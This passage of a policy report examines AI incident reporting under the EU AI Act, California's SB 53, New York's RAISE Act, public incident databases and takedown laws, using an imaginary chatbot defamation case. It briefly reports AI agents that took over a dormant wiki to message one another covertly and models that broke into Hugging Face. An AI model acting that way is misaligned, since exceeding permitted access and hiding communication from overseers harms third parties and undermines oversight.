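Under the code, a serious incident is "resolved" only once the developer has adopted measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. This definition helps people who want more than the removal of one output, because a company that only deleted a single answer would struggle to meet it. The company might not have to retrain the model, though, since a filter might be enough.

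Signatories also commit to letting users and third parties report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). That assessment of the leading developers found no information about an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents.

In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about AI agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki. The agents made about 18,000 posts there over two months to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered this before the company or any regulator did. The Commission would not say when OpenAI filed the report, so outsiders can't judge whether the company met the "without undue delay" standard.

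The case also shows gaps in the reporting duty. The code's deadlines apply to particular harms, and nobody had shown measurable harm. Article 55 also applies only once a model is on the market, so it is arguable whether it covers incidents caused by an internal research model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that another incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, was reportable but that future ones may not be.

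The Commission appears to follow up. By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. A harmed community would most want an answer to that last question, but the companies owe their answers to the Commission.

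### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require developers to report incidents. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to CIO Dive. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* says that an amendment dated 27 March 2026 brought New York's law closer to California's, with a threshold based on revenue and lower penalties.

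Both laws concern "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* gives this figure for New York. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
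| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York's reporting period starts earlier than California's and also ends sooner. According to City & State (2025), a developer in New York must report when it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, while California requires a report only once an incident has definitely taken place. A company in California could therefore spend weeks establishing what happened before its 15 days to report begin.

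Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes the New York penalties and notes that injured people cannot sue under the law. The new office will register developers, charge them fees and publish annual reports on AI safety risks, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

New York also lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge in its report if an unrelated company has modified the model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This is fair to the developer, but the report may not show whose change caused the harm.

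What most limits these laws for harmed communities is the definition of an incident. SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical settings it acquired in training), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
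- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The definition does not include discrimination, defamation or demeaning claims about a minority.

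Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for anyone, not only developers, to report a critical safety incident. The person reporting must explain why the event meets the law's definition, which will be difficult without access to the company's records. The law exempts individual reports from public records requests and requires the office to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. New York may create a similar process, since it borrowed so much from California, but its office has not yet shown how it will work with the public.

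### Which harms would trigger a report

| Harm | Article 73 | Article 55 | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death linked to a chatbot | Usually no | Yes, if the model poses systemic risk and probably contributed | Almost certainly no |
| A biased hiring tool | Yes, from December 2027 | Possibly | No |
| The chatbot in the imaginary case | No | Possibly | No |

Suppose a teenager dies by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. A death is the clearest example of a serious incident under the AI Act, but Article 73 would usually not apply because a chatbot for casual conversation is not a high-risk system. If the underlying model poses systemic risk, its developer must report the incident under Article 55, and a signatory of the code has ten days to do so. The company that runs the companion app does not have this duty if it only licenses the model, even though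 it holds the conversations. In California, a lawyer might call the chatbot's behaviour a loss of control, but that would be a strained reading of a law aimed at catastrophes.

The Commission's draft is clearest on the example of the hiring tool. From December 2027, the provider of a newly marketed tool that excludes candidates by ethnicity would have to report the discrimination, investigate it and correct the fault, and the equality body would learn of it. Today, a rejected applicant who suspects bias cannot count on any of these reports. If the tool runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's developer might also have to report under Article 55, provided it learned of the discrimination and the model contributed to it.

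In the imaginary case, the social network has nothing to report under Article 73. It is less clear whether the developer must report under Article 55. A false claim that a named person has a criminal conviction is inaccurate personal information, so it may breach EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. On a literal reading of the definition, that could be a serious incident. If the AI Office applied the "large scale" test to models too, a false claim about one woman would not meet it, but false claims about thousands of people might. The insults to her whole community are harder to classify as a serious incident, because it is unclear which EU obligation they breach. The organiser could still write to the developer and the AI Office with evidence that other people had received similar answers.

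### Lessons from nine other industries

Aviation, medicine and other dangerous industries have collected incident reports for decades. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed US reporting systems for nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems on seven dimensions:

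- the goal, which is either to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
- whether the incidents concern safety, rights or security;
- how far the risk has developed, from a hazard to a near miss to actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- whether the reporter is named openly, known only to the recipient, or anonymous;
- what follows, such as information sharing, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action.

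The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to need opposite designs. People who can choose whether to report a mistake may keep quiet if the recipient can fine them. The Commission's draft guidance nevertheless assigns both goals to Article 73, which is meant to provide early warnings and establish clear accountability.

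Wei and Heim suggest that separate systems may work better. Companies could share information voluntarily to learn, as US airlines do, while members of the public report through another system that can lead to an audit. The public system would be more useful to the organiser than anything the AI Act's reporting rules now offer.

US pilots can report their own errors to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned. The aviation regulator generally does not use these reports to punish pilots. A similar system might encourage engineers at AI companies to report problems early. It would help injured people less, because they need the company's name and want the regulator to use its powers.

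The AI Act relies almost entirely on the provider to report incidents, with some help from the deployer. Aviation and healthcare draw on many more people. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One central system supplies most of the reports, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff provided 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%. In a study of an emergency department, staff identified most new incidents, but patients and their families also helped find some.

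The AI rules are also weak on follow-up. An authority that receives a report under Article 73 must act within seven days, but the article does not require it to publish the lessons or pass them to other developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have voluntarily agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. According to the Future of Life Institute, the agreement focuses on national security and public safety, so a pattern of false claims about a minority would probably fall outside it.

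### How serious an incident should have to be

The main argument for a narrow definition is that regulators have limited time. The Commission warns in its draft that without a filter, authorities would receive many reports that require no action. Chatbots give millions of answers a day and many are wrong, so a duty to report each breach of someone's rights could make the reports about deaths easy to miss. This is a good reason not to demand a full report within 15 days for every false statement.

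A second argument is that broad duties discourage candour. Deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so managers who fear a fine may prefer not to look for incidents. To reassure them, the code of practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the argument applies more strongly to voluntary reports than to mandatory ones, since a company that conceals a reportable incident also risks a fine.

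The "large scale" test depends on facts that few people have. A rejected applicant knows about her own rejection, and an employer knows about its own applicants. Often only the provider can see that the same thing is happening at many employers, and the provider also decides whether the incident is large enough to report. If it never looks for the pattern, it can believe in good faith that it has nothing to report.

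EU law on medical devices offers a way round this problem. Manufacturers must report each serious incident, as well as any statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of lesser incidents. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would not need to send the AI Office every complaint about an invented criminal record, but would have to report a sharp rise in such complaints after an update.

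## What public incident databases record and what follows an entry

Public incident databases cover many harms that the reporting laws leave out, including false accusations and biased decisions that affect one person. But the organisations that run them cannot demand information from developers, order a change to a model, impose a fine or award compensation, so an entry only matters if it leads someone else to act.

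### The three main databases

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, hoping that AI companies would learn from one another's failures as airlines do. A non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Its editors base each entry on published documents, mostly news articles.

The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor to give policymakers evidence. The monitor uses language models to sort news stories from around the world into incidents, hazards (events that could lead to harm) and unrelated stories. The OECD has also published a common framework for reporting incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says that his database helped lay the groundwork for the framework, and that the framework prompted the standards bodies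 ETSI and ISO to start work on incident standards.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope. It includes controversies as well as incidents, and it records harm to people who never used the system.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of entries | Public submissions that editors review | News stories that language models sort | Public submissions that editors review |
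| Size | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | More than 2,000 incidents |

The first two sizes come from *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (April 2026). *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the three databases define incidents and harms in conflicting ways, which makes their data hard to compare. So the first two sizes do not show that the OECD finds six times as much harm.

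The databases are growing quickly. The AI Incident Database had just over 750 incidents in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and 962 in March 2025. It has since added nearly 40 a month. Its incident numbers had reached 1697 by September 2026, according to its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page, but the true count may be lower because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates. Incidents in the OECD monitor rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

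### One submission to the AI Incident Database

Suppose the organiser wants a public record of the chatbot's false claim that she has a criminal conviction. Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database, even anonymously, and its *About* page encourages people to submit when in doubt. She submits a "report", meaning a document somebody has already published, such as a news article or a court filing, rather than a statement of her own, as she would with a regulator.

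If no journalist has covered the chatbot, the current rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) still allow editors to accept a first-hand social media post, provided it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. Editors try to avoid screenshots of unknown origin. The organiser should probably find the user who had the original conversation and ask them to post a dated account of it.

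An editor then checks five things:

- whether the source describes a specific event;
- whether it identifies an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown;
- whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI;
- whether somebody suffered harm, or nearly did;
- whether at least one source supports the main facts.

For a chatbot's false or offensive answer to qualify as an incident, editors look for something more, such as someone relying on the answer, repeated harmful conversations or psychological injury. The organiser can point to her damaged reputation, which the database counts as harm. The insults to her whole community are a weaker case. If the sources show only that the chatbot tends to produce them, an editor may file the material as an "issue", the category for hazards that have not yet led to a specific harmful event.

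The editor also has to decide whether the event is new. If it isn't, the editor adds the new article, lawsuit or official inquiry to the existing entry. If the chatbot invents a conviction for someone else, the editor can record a "variant", meaning a separate event with the same system and similar causes and harms. Several variants would help the organiser show a pattern. But a coordinated campaign against thousands of people can be a single incident, so the number of entries is a poor measure of the number of victims.

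Next, the editor writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in the developer, the deployer, the system and the people harmed. Editors must not guess who the developer is, so if no source reveals whose model the social network licenses, they leave the developer's name out of the entry. Editors describe harmed people as a group first and add a name only when useful, so the organiser may be able to stay anonymous.

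The guide has no step for telling the developer about the entry. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* page invites the companies named in an entry to explain what happened, why, and what they will do about it, but they have no duty to reply.

The editors have no deadline. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that a report can take days, weeks or months to appear in an incident database. The AI Incident Database lists only two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton. Atherton has contributed 902 incidents, more than half of the total, so the database's coverage depends heavily on one person's time.

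### What happened after 962 incidents

Richards and colleagues made the most detailed study of what happens after an incident is added to a database. They downloaded the AI Incident Database on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They first sorted all the incidents by who had built the system, who had used it and who had been harmed. Then they read all 638 reports attached to the 48 incidents for which editors had recorded a response. Finally, they compared incidents that had drawn a response with similar ones that had not.

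Members of the public going about ordinary life were among those harmed in 39% of incidents, users of the system in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%. These groups overlap. Six kinds of incident kept recurring:

- social media feeds that show people harmful or false content, as when TikTok's feed led new users to misleading material about the war in Ukraine within an hour;
- Tesla crashes, of which there were 41;
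- language models from large technology companies that cause harm inside another business's product;
- government systems, especially police tools such as ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings;
- deepfakes that anonymous users share on social media;
- scams, of which there were 44, nearly all using deepfakes.

Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, covering 5% of incidents. At the time, the database defined a response as an official public statement from the developer or deployer, and only five of the 163 met that definition. No company appeared to have submitted a response itself.

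Most of the others recorded what victims, campaigners or lawmakers had done. Some were remarks that a journalist or regulator had obtained from a company, and the company often blamed someone else. After a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer's spokesperson pointed out that hospitals could adjust it. The five official statements included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a report from the maker of a security robot that had hit a toddler, and Google's admission that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images. These companies promised to improve, but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

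Richards and colleagues found that responses were less common when it was clear which company was responsible. Incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the cases with a response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the cases with a response.

The responses in those cases came from other people, so they do not show that anonymous wrongdoers are more accountable. When fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school circulated in 2023, parents organised, the police investigated, the state committed to drafting new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill on such images. The developer of the image tool played no recorded part. The numbers are also small, since 29% of 48 incidents is 14.

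In seven incidents that drew a response, a company had harmed users of a system it had both built and deployed. Public authorities held the company to account in three of them, in part using existing trade and data laws. In the other four, the company mostly just made a statement, although one temporarily disabled some features. Richards and colleagues conclude that exposure alone may not get a powerful company to act.

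The two Microsoft cases also suggest that organisations get better treatment than individuals. Microsoft opened an official inquiry within a month after its AI harmed an organisation, but when Tay harmed individuals, it wrote only a blog post. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the charities the chatbot accused of fraud should complain alongside the organiser.

The finding closest to the imaginary case is discouraging because the database contained no responses where another business had deployed a large company's language model.

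### A broader count of responses

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) report a very different figure. They had a language model read one news article for each of 9,705 entries across the three databases and list every action that followed the incident. The model listed at least one action for 95% of the entries from the AI Incident Database.

The gap exists mainly because they counted much more, including any lawsuit, police inquiry, apology or promise, whoever was behind it. Depending on the database, legal or regulatory action appeared in 34% to 45% of the entries they could classify, and compensation and other financial or commercial measures in 13% to 16%.

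Between 20% and 25% of these entries mentioned a restriction on the AI system, such as disabling a feature or pausing the service in one country. This is probably the closest thing to an estimate of how often the public record shows a change to the product, though a rough one. It excludes entries with no reported action (35% of the OECD's) and technical safeguards, which the study counted separately. Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether companies had done what the articles reported. They also warn that the press reports lawsuits and fines more readily than engineering fixes.

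### What the records cannot show

Some harms rarely become news, so they seldom reach the databases. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to under-represent harms to marginalised groups, harms inside private organisations and harms that occur through routine administration. Gradual harm is also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from the three databases and notes that growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produces a single event to report. All the accounts came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms rather than from children.

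The records also don't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many times people used each system without harm. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. That might mean its products are dangerous, or only that many people use them and journalists write about them.

Reporting biases also distort trends over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two that work in opposite directions. Public interest in AI produces more reports, while incidents that have become routine attract less coverage. According to the paper, under-reporting is probably much the larger problem. If so, harm could be rising even when the number of recorded incidents stays flat.

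An entry does not prove what caused the harm either, because the editors do not investigate and companies seldom publish technical details. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The recorded cause was "distributional bias", which is too general for an engineer to know what to fix. The organiser's entry would probably be no more precise.

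### What an entry can lead to

An entry's clearest effect is on research. According to its *Harm Taxonomy* page, MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in the AI Incident Database across 13 types of harm. Pi and colleagues also drew on the database for their study of 43 disputes. Journalists use it too. McGregor notes that the Guardian relied on the database's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale.

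The database influences law less directly. It helped shape the OECD's framework, and policymakers can cite its figures when they argue for new rules. In the New Jersey case, however, the pressure on lawmakers came from the students, their parents and the press, and the entry recorded what they did.

In a lawsuit, an entry is most useful for finding evidence. If the social network claims that it could not have foreseen the false conviction, the organiser's lawyer can search for earlier incidents with the same chatbot. The lawyer would rely on the articles and court filings cited in those entries, because an entry is only an editor's summary of allegations and does not establish liability.

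There appears to be no documented case in which an entry led a developer to change a model. The changes that the databases record followed other pressures. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT answers personal questions, and added reminders to take breaks, after public criticism of how it treated users in distress. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator, and restored the service once it had fixed several of the violations.

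Some developers may still learn from the databases privately, though a harmed community cannot count on it. The AI Incident Database's intended readers include engineers and product managers, and one who added a filter after reading about another company's chatbot would have no reason to announce it.

### The operators' advice to companies and governments

McGregor wanted companies and governments to collect and share incidents too. In June 2026, eight years after he started, he acknowledged that this had not happened as he had hoped.

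McGregor blames liability law for much of the companies' reluctance to document harms. A plaintiff seeking damages has to prove harm, and a company that keeps detailed records of harms may have to give the plaintiff those records. The companies that best understand a failure therefore have the most reason not to write it down. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability.

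He advises governments to start by recording security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, and to label the data clearly as security data. Governments already collect reports of software vulnerabilities, and few people object. Collecting evidence that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits is much harder politically. Once governments have built the capacity, they could record other harms too.

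This advice is realistic, and it could lead to better models if engineers hear about more failures. But it offers little to the organiser, because the company's records would stay private and a false claim about a criminal conviction is not a security incident.

The US government already seems to favour security in AI incident reporting. In October 2026 a White House task force put a defence official in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

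### Proposals for a national database

CSET proposes a hybrid incident reporting system for the United States. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and anyone, including journalists and watchdogs, could use a simple public channel. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents and recommend changes, as transport accident investigators do. CSET argues that each kind of reporting fails by itself, citing healthcare, where voluntary systems missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

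For someone like the organiser, the investigation agency would be the biggest improvement on today's databases, since it could look for the cause of a failure instead of relying on press reports. But its recommendations might not bind the developer.

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, also wants a national database. Reporting would be mandatory for deaths and other serious events, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures, according to Bloomberg Government. A chatbot's demeaning outputs would at best fall under voluntary reporting. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a similar federal reporting hub that would start with the OECD's definitions.

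Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, objects that a sweeping reporting system would burden companies and collect information of little use. He would limit it to critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also warns that reports could invite lawsuits, and that this risk would make such a law hard to pass. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replies that participation would protect companies by giving them documents to show that they acted reasonably.

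Her argument works for a company that fixes the faults it reports. If a company reports a fault and doesn't fix it, the same documents would prove that it knew. That is a good reason for such a company to oppose the database, but hardly a reason for the public to oppose it. Thierer's point about useless information is stronger, because the existing databases hold thousands of entries too vague for an engineer to use.

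A more modest bill is before Congress. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) on 18 June. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, run a voluntary reporting programme and set up a national database of AI flaws. (The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced a week later, would instead oblige developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous activity.)

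The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on an AI system's safety, security or undesirable effects. The definition doesn't require proof of harm or bad intent. It could therefore suit a community better than the AI Incident Database's rules, because a chatbot's repeated insults to a minority might count as a flaw before anyone can identify a specific injury.

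The amendment is more cautious about incidents than about flaws. NIST would only bring people together to consider whether voluntary incident tracking is useful and worth the cost, and would report to Congress within three years. The bill would not require developers to answer reports or fix flaws. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

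## What tests of platform and developer reporting channels show

The company behind an AI product can act on a complaint the same day, without waiting for a regulator, a court or a journalist. People can complain by flagging content to the platform that hosts it or by reporting a model's behaviour to the developer. Platforms handle huge numbers of flags, and some laws now set deadlines for handling them. Fewer rules cover reports to developers, and there is much less evidence about what happens to those reports.

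In the imaginary case, the organiser could flag the screenshots that call her a criminal. If the social network removes them, people stop seeing those posts, but the chatbot can still repeat the claim to anyone who asks about her. To prevent that, she has to reach someone who can change the chatbot or the model. The screenshots are also her best evidence, and many come from users who want to expose the chatbot, so she should save dated copies before flagging any.

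### From a flag to an appeal

On a large platform, a flag typically goes through these steps:

1. The person chooses a category, such as harassment or nudity, which largely determines which rule the platform applies.
2. Software sorts the report. It may remove the post, close the report or pass it to a moderator.
3. The moderator compares the post with the rules and may send a difficult case to specialists, such as a legal or child safety team.
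4. The platform tells the person what it has decided.
5. The person can appeal, usually to the same company.

A report can go through most of this process without anyone reading it. In July 2024 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, ruled on an AI-generated nude image of an Indian public figure. A user had reported the image on Instagram, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it. The system also closed the user's appeal. Meta removed the image only after the user went to the Board.

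For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people who had dealt with platforms after someone shared intimate images of them without their consent. They found the reporting processes hostile, opaque and ineffective. Thirteen interviews can't show how often reports fail, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk about them. To measure the failure rate, researchers have to file reports themselves.

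### The 2024 test on X

Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested X's reporting channels in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*. They used AI to create nude images of five fictional women, and checked with face recognition and reverse image searches that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five images from each of ten new accounts, making 50 posts.

The researchers reported 25 of the posts under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity and the other 25 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice. The core messages were almost identical. Both said the reporter had not consented to the photo being posted, but she claimed to be the woman in the photo in the nudity reports and the copyright owner in the DMCA reports. The researchers added legal statements to the DMCA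 reports because X had asked for more information when they tried a shorter version.

They then watched the posts for three weeks.

| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20 on average | No removals in 21 days |
| Effect on the accounts that posted them | Temporary suspension of all five | None |

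X removed all the reported images of a given woman within minutes of one another, so the 25 removals may reflect only about five separate decisions. Even so, the contrast is too large to be explained by chance.

The test has other limits. X's nudity form asked for official identification, which an invented woman cannot have, so X may have treated some real victims better. The posts carried pornographic hashtags and could have been mistaken for the consensual adult content that X allows. They also got only about eight views each, and all five images showed young white women. These limits don't excuse X's three weeks of silence, since it could have asked for better proof.

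Qiwei and colleagues attribute the difference to the law. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice risks liability, whereas X wrote its own nudity policy and no outside body enforced it. The test can't rule out that other differences between the two procedures explain the result, but the legal explanation is the most plausible.

Copyright is still a poor remedy for intimate images. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a woman can use this route for a selfie but usually not for a picture someone else took. X also passed the details in a copyright report, including the reporter's name and street address, to the user who posted the image. A woman who reports a violent former partner could reveal her new address to him. In earlier trials, reporting an image did not lead X to remove an identical copy, even from the same account.

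These results describe X in 2024, before US law set a deadline for removing intimate images. The University of Michigan's information school gave October 2026 as the study's conference publication date, but the data are from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test under the new law.

### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created the kind of legal duty that Qiwei and colleagues had called for. A platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows or someone she has authorised. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies.

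A valid request is in writing and contains:

- a physical or electronic signature;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual, with any relevant information;
- contact details.

The Act covers AI-generated images if a reasonable person could not tell them from real ones. It applies mainly to services whose main purpose is to provide a forum for users' content, such as social networks and video sites. The organiser could use this procedure if someone used the social network's chatbot to undress her in a photograph and then posted the result. The Act doesn't cover text, so she could not use the procedure for the false claim about her conviction or the insults to her community.

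Congress gave platforms a year to prepare. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the rule on 19 May 2026. It can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026), but it cannot remove an image itself. Someone whose request has gone unanswered for 48 hours can report the platform at TakeItDown.ftc.gov (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The Act's removal section relies on the FTC for enforcement and does not give that person a right to sue the platform.

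The FTC's guidance for businesses is more demanding than the Act in some respects. It advises platforms to give each request a tracking number, tell people what happened to it and explain any refusal. The Act doesn't mention tracking numbers or explanations, so a platform might argue it can comply without them. The guidance also notes that the protection extends to people without an account, which matters to victims who learn about an image from a friend.

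Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reviewed the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline, it had found some way to report AI-generated intimate images on every service except Apple's App Store. X had added an option that names the Act. Bluesky required people to log in, and Snap had no option specific to deepfakes in its app. Victims may struggle to find the forms because ads for paid removal services can push the forms down the search results.

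Indicator did not test whether the platforms removed anything, and having a reporting form is weak evidence that they do. X already had a form in 2024. Advocates told Axios (*What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law*, 2026) that companies would not implement the law properly without court cases. The FTC does not appear to have brought such a case against a platform so far.

On 20 May 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent warnings to 12 nudification websites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In its letter (2026), the FTC faulted the companies for having no procedure for requesting removal and gave each one 48 hours to get in touch about its plan to comply. Under this Act, a site could apparently fix that by adding a form and responding promptly to each request, even if its users kept making nude images of other people.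 The EU's ban on such systems goes further because it applies to the tool itself.

Removal also requires the victim to find and report each new image. A platform can reduce this work with hashing, which gives an image a digital fingerprint so that software can block further uploads of it. But users can evade hashing by editing the image, and a new image from the same AI tool has a different fingerprint.

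### The risk of wrongful removals

Critics of the 48-hour rule argue that it will make platforms remove lawful content. A platform that misses the deadline risks a large penalty, but the Act protects it from liability if it mistakenly removes something in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She is particularly worried about false reports against trans people, sex workers who post consensual content, and political speech that the administration dislikes.

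Moderators often can't tell from an image whether the person in it agreed to its publication. If they remove an image by mistake, the Act gives the person who posted it no way to object. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with the DMCA, which lets users contest a removal and have the material restored.

The case for a short deadline is also strong. Qiwei and colleagues cite research that online content peaks within 30 hours, so even a platform that meets the 48-hour deadline may act after most viewers have seen the image. Allowing a week for careful review would make the rule much less useful. Temporarily removing a lawful picture usually does less harm than leaving a fake nude online, though this is less clear for a news photograph just before an election.

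Letting posters appeal and penalising people who repeatedly file false requests could solve much of the problem without changing the deadline. The Act does not require platforms to publish figures on requests, so it is hard to judge how common wrongful removals are. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges platforms to add these figures to their transparency reports.

The objection would be stronger against a similar rule for text. A moderator can usually see whether an image is sexual, but may need days to find out whether a woman has a criminal record. A platform with 48 hours to decide might delete every post that mentions an accusation, including posts that expose the chatbot's mistake.

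### The EU's procedures for users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers all illegal content, including text, and gives both sides more ways to contest a decision. Other EU and national laws define what is illegal. The organiser could argue that the screenshots defame her and, in many countries, that some of the insults illegally incite hatred. A post that is merely offensive or inaccurate might not break any law.

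| Procedure | Who can use it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and action (Article 16) | Anyone | Decision in a "timely" manner |
| Priority notices (Article 22) | Approved organisations, called trusted flaggers | Decision "without undue delay" |
| Appeal to the platform (Article 20) | The person who sent the notice, or the user whose post the platform restricted | At least six months to file; decision in a "timely" manner |
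| Outside dispute body (Article 21) | The same people | Normally 90 days, or up to 180 in very complex cases |

A notice under Article 16 must say where the content is and explain why it is illegal, and normally includes the sender's name and email address. The platform must confirm receipt and tell the sender what it decided and how to challenge the decision. Qualified staff must supervise appeals, so a platform can't leave them entirely to software, which is how Instagram handled the appeal in the Oversight Board's case. Platforms that are small businesses are generally exempt from the rules on appeals, dispute bodies and trusted flaggers.

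The organiser might get a faster answer through a trusted flagger. National regulators give this status to organisations with expertise in particular kinds of illegal content, and platforms must deal with their notices first. An anti-racism group with this status could send all the screenshots together and explain the pattern, but the platform would still make the decision.

If the platform refuses twice, she can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. This costs her little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if she wins. The body's decision isn't binding, so the platform may still leave the post up. She can also complain to the national regulator responsible for the DSA or go to court.

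The Act deals better than the US rule with wrongful removals. A platform generally has to give reasons to the user whose post it removes, that user can appeal, and the platform must temporarily stop handling notices from people who frequently send plainly unfounded ones. But the Act's timetable is vaguer. Someone depicted in a fake nude has a clear 48-hour deadline to rely on in the US, while in the EU she may have to argue about what "timely" means.

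All of these procedures are written for specific items of content that a user supplied and the platform stored. It is less clear whether they cover an answer that a platform's own chatbot composes in a private conversation, so the organiser can be more confident about using them to report the screenshots than to report the chatbot.

### What ChatGPT's designation changes

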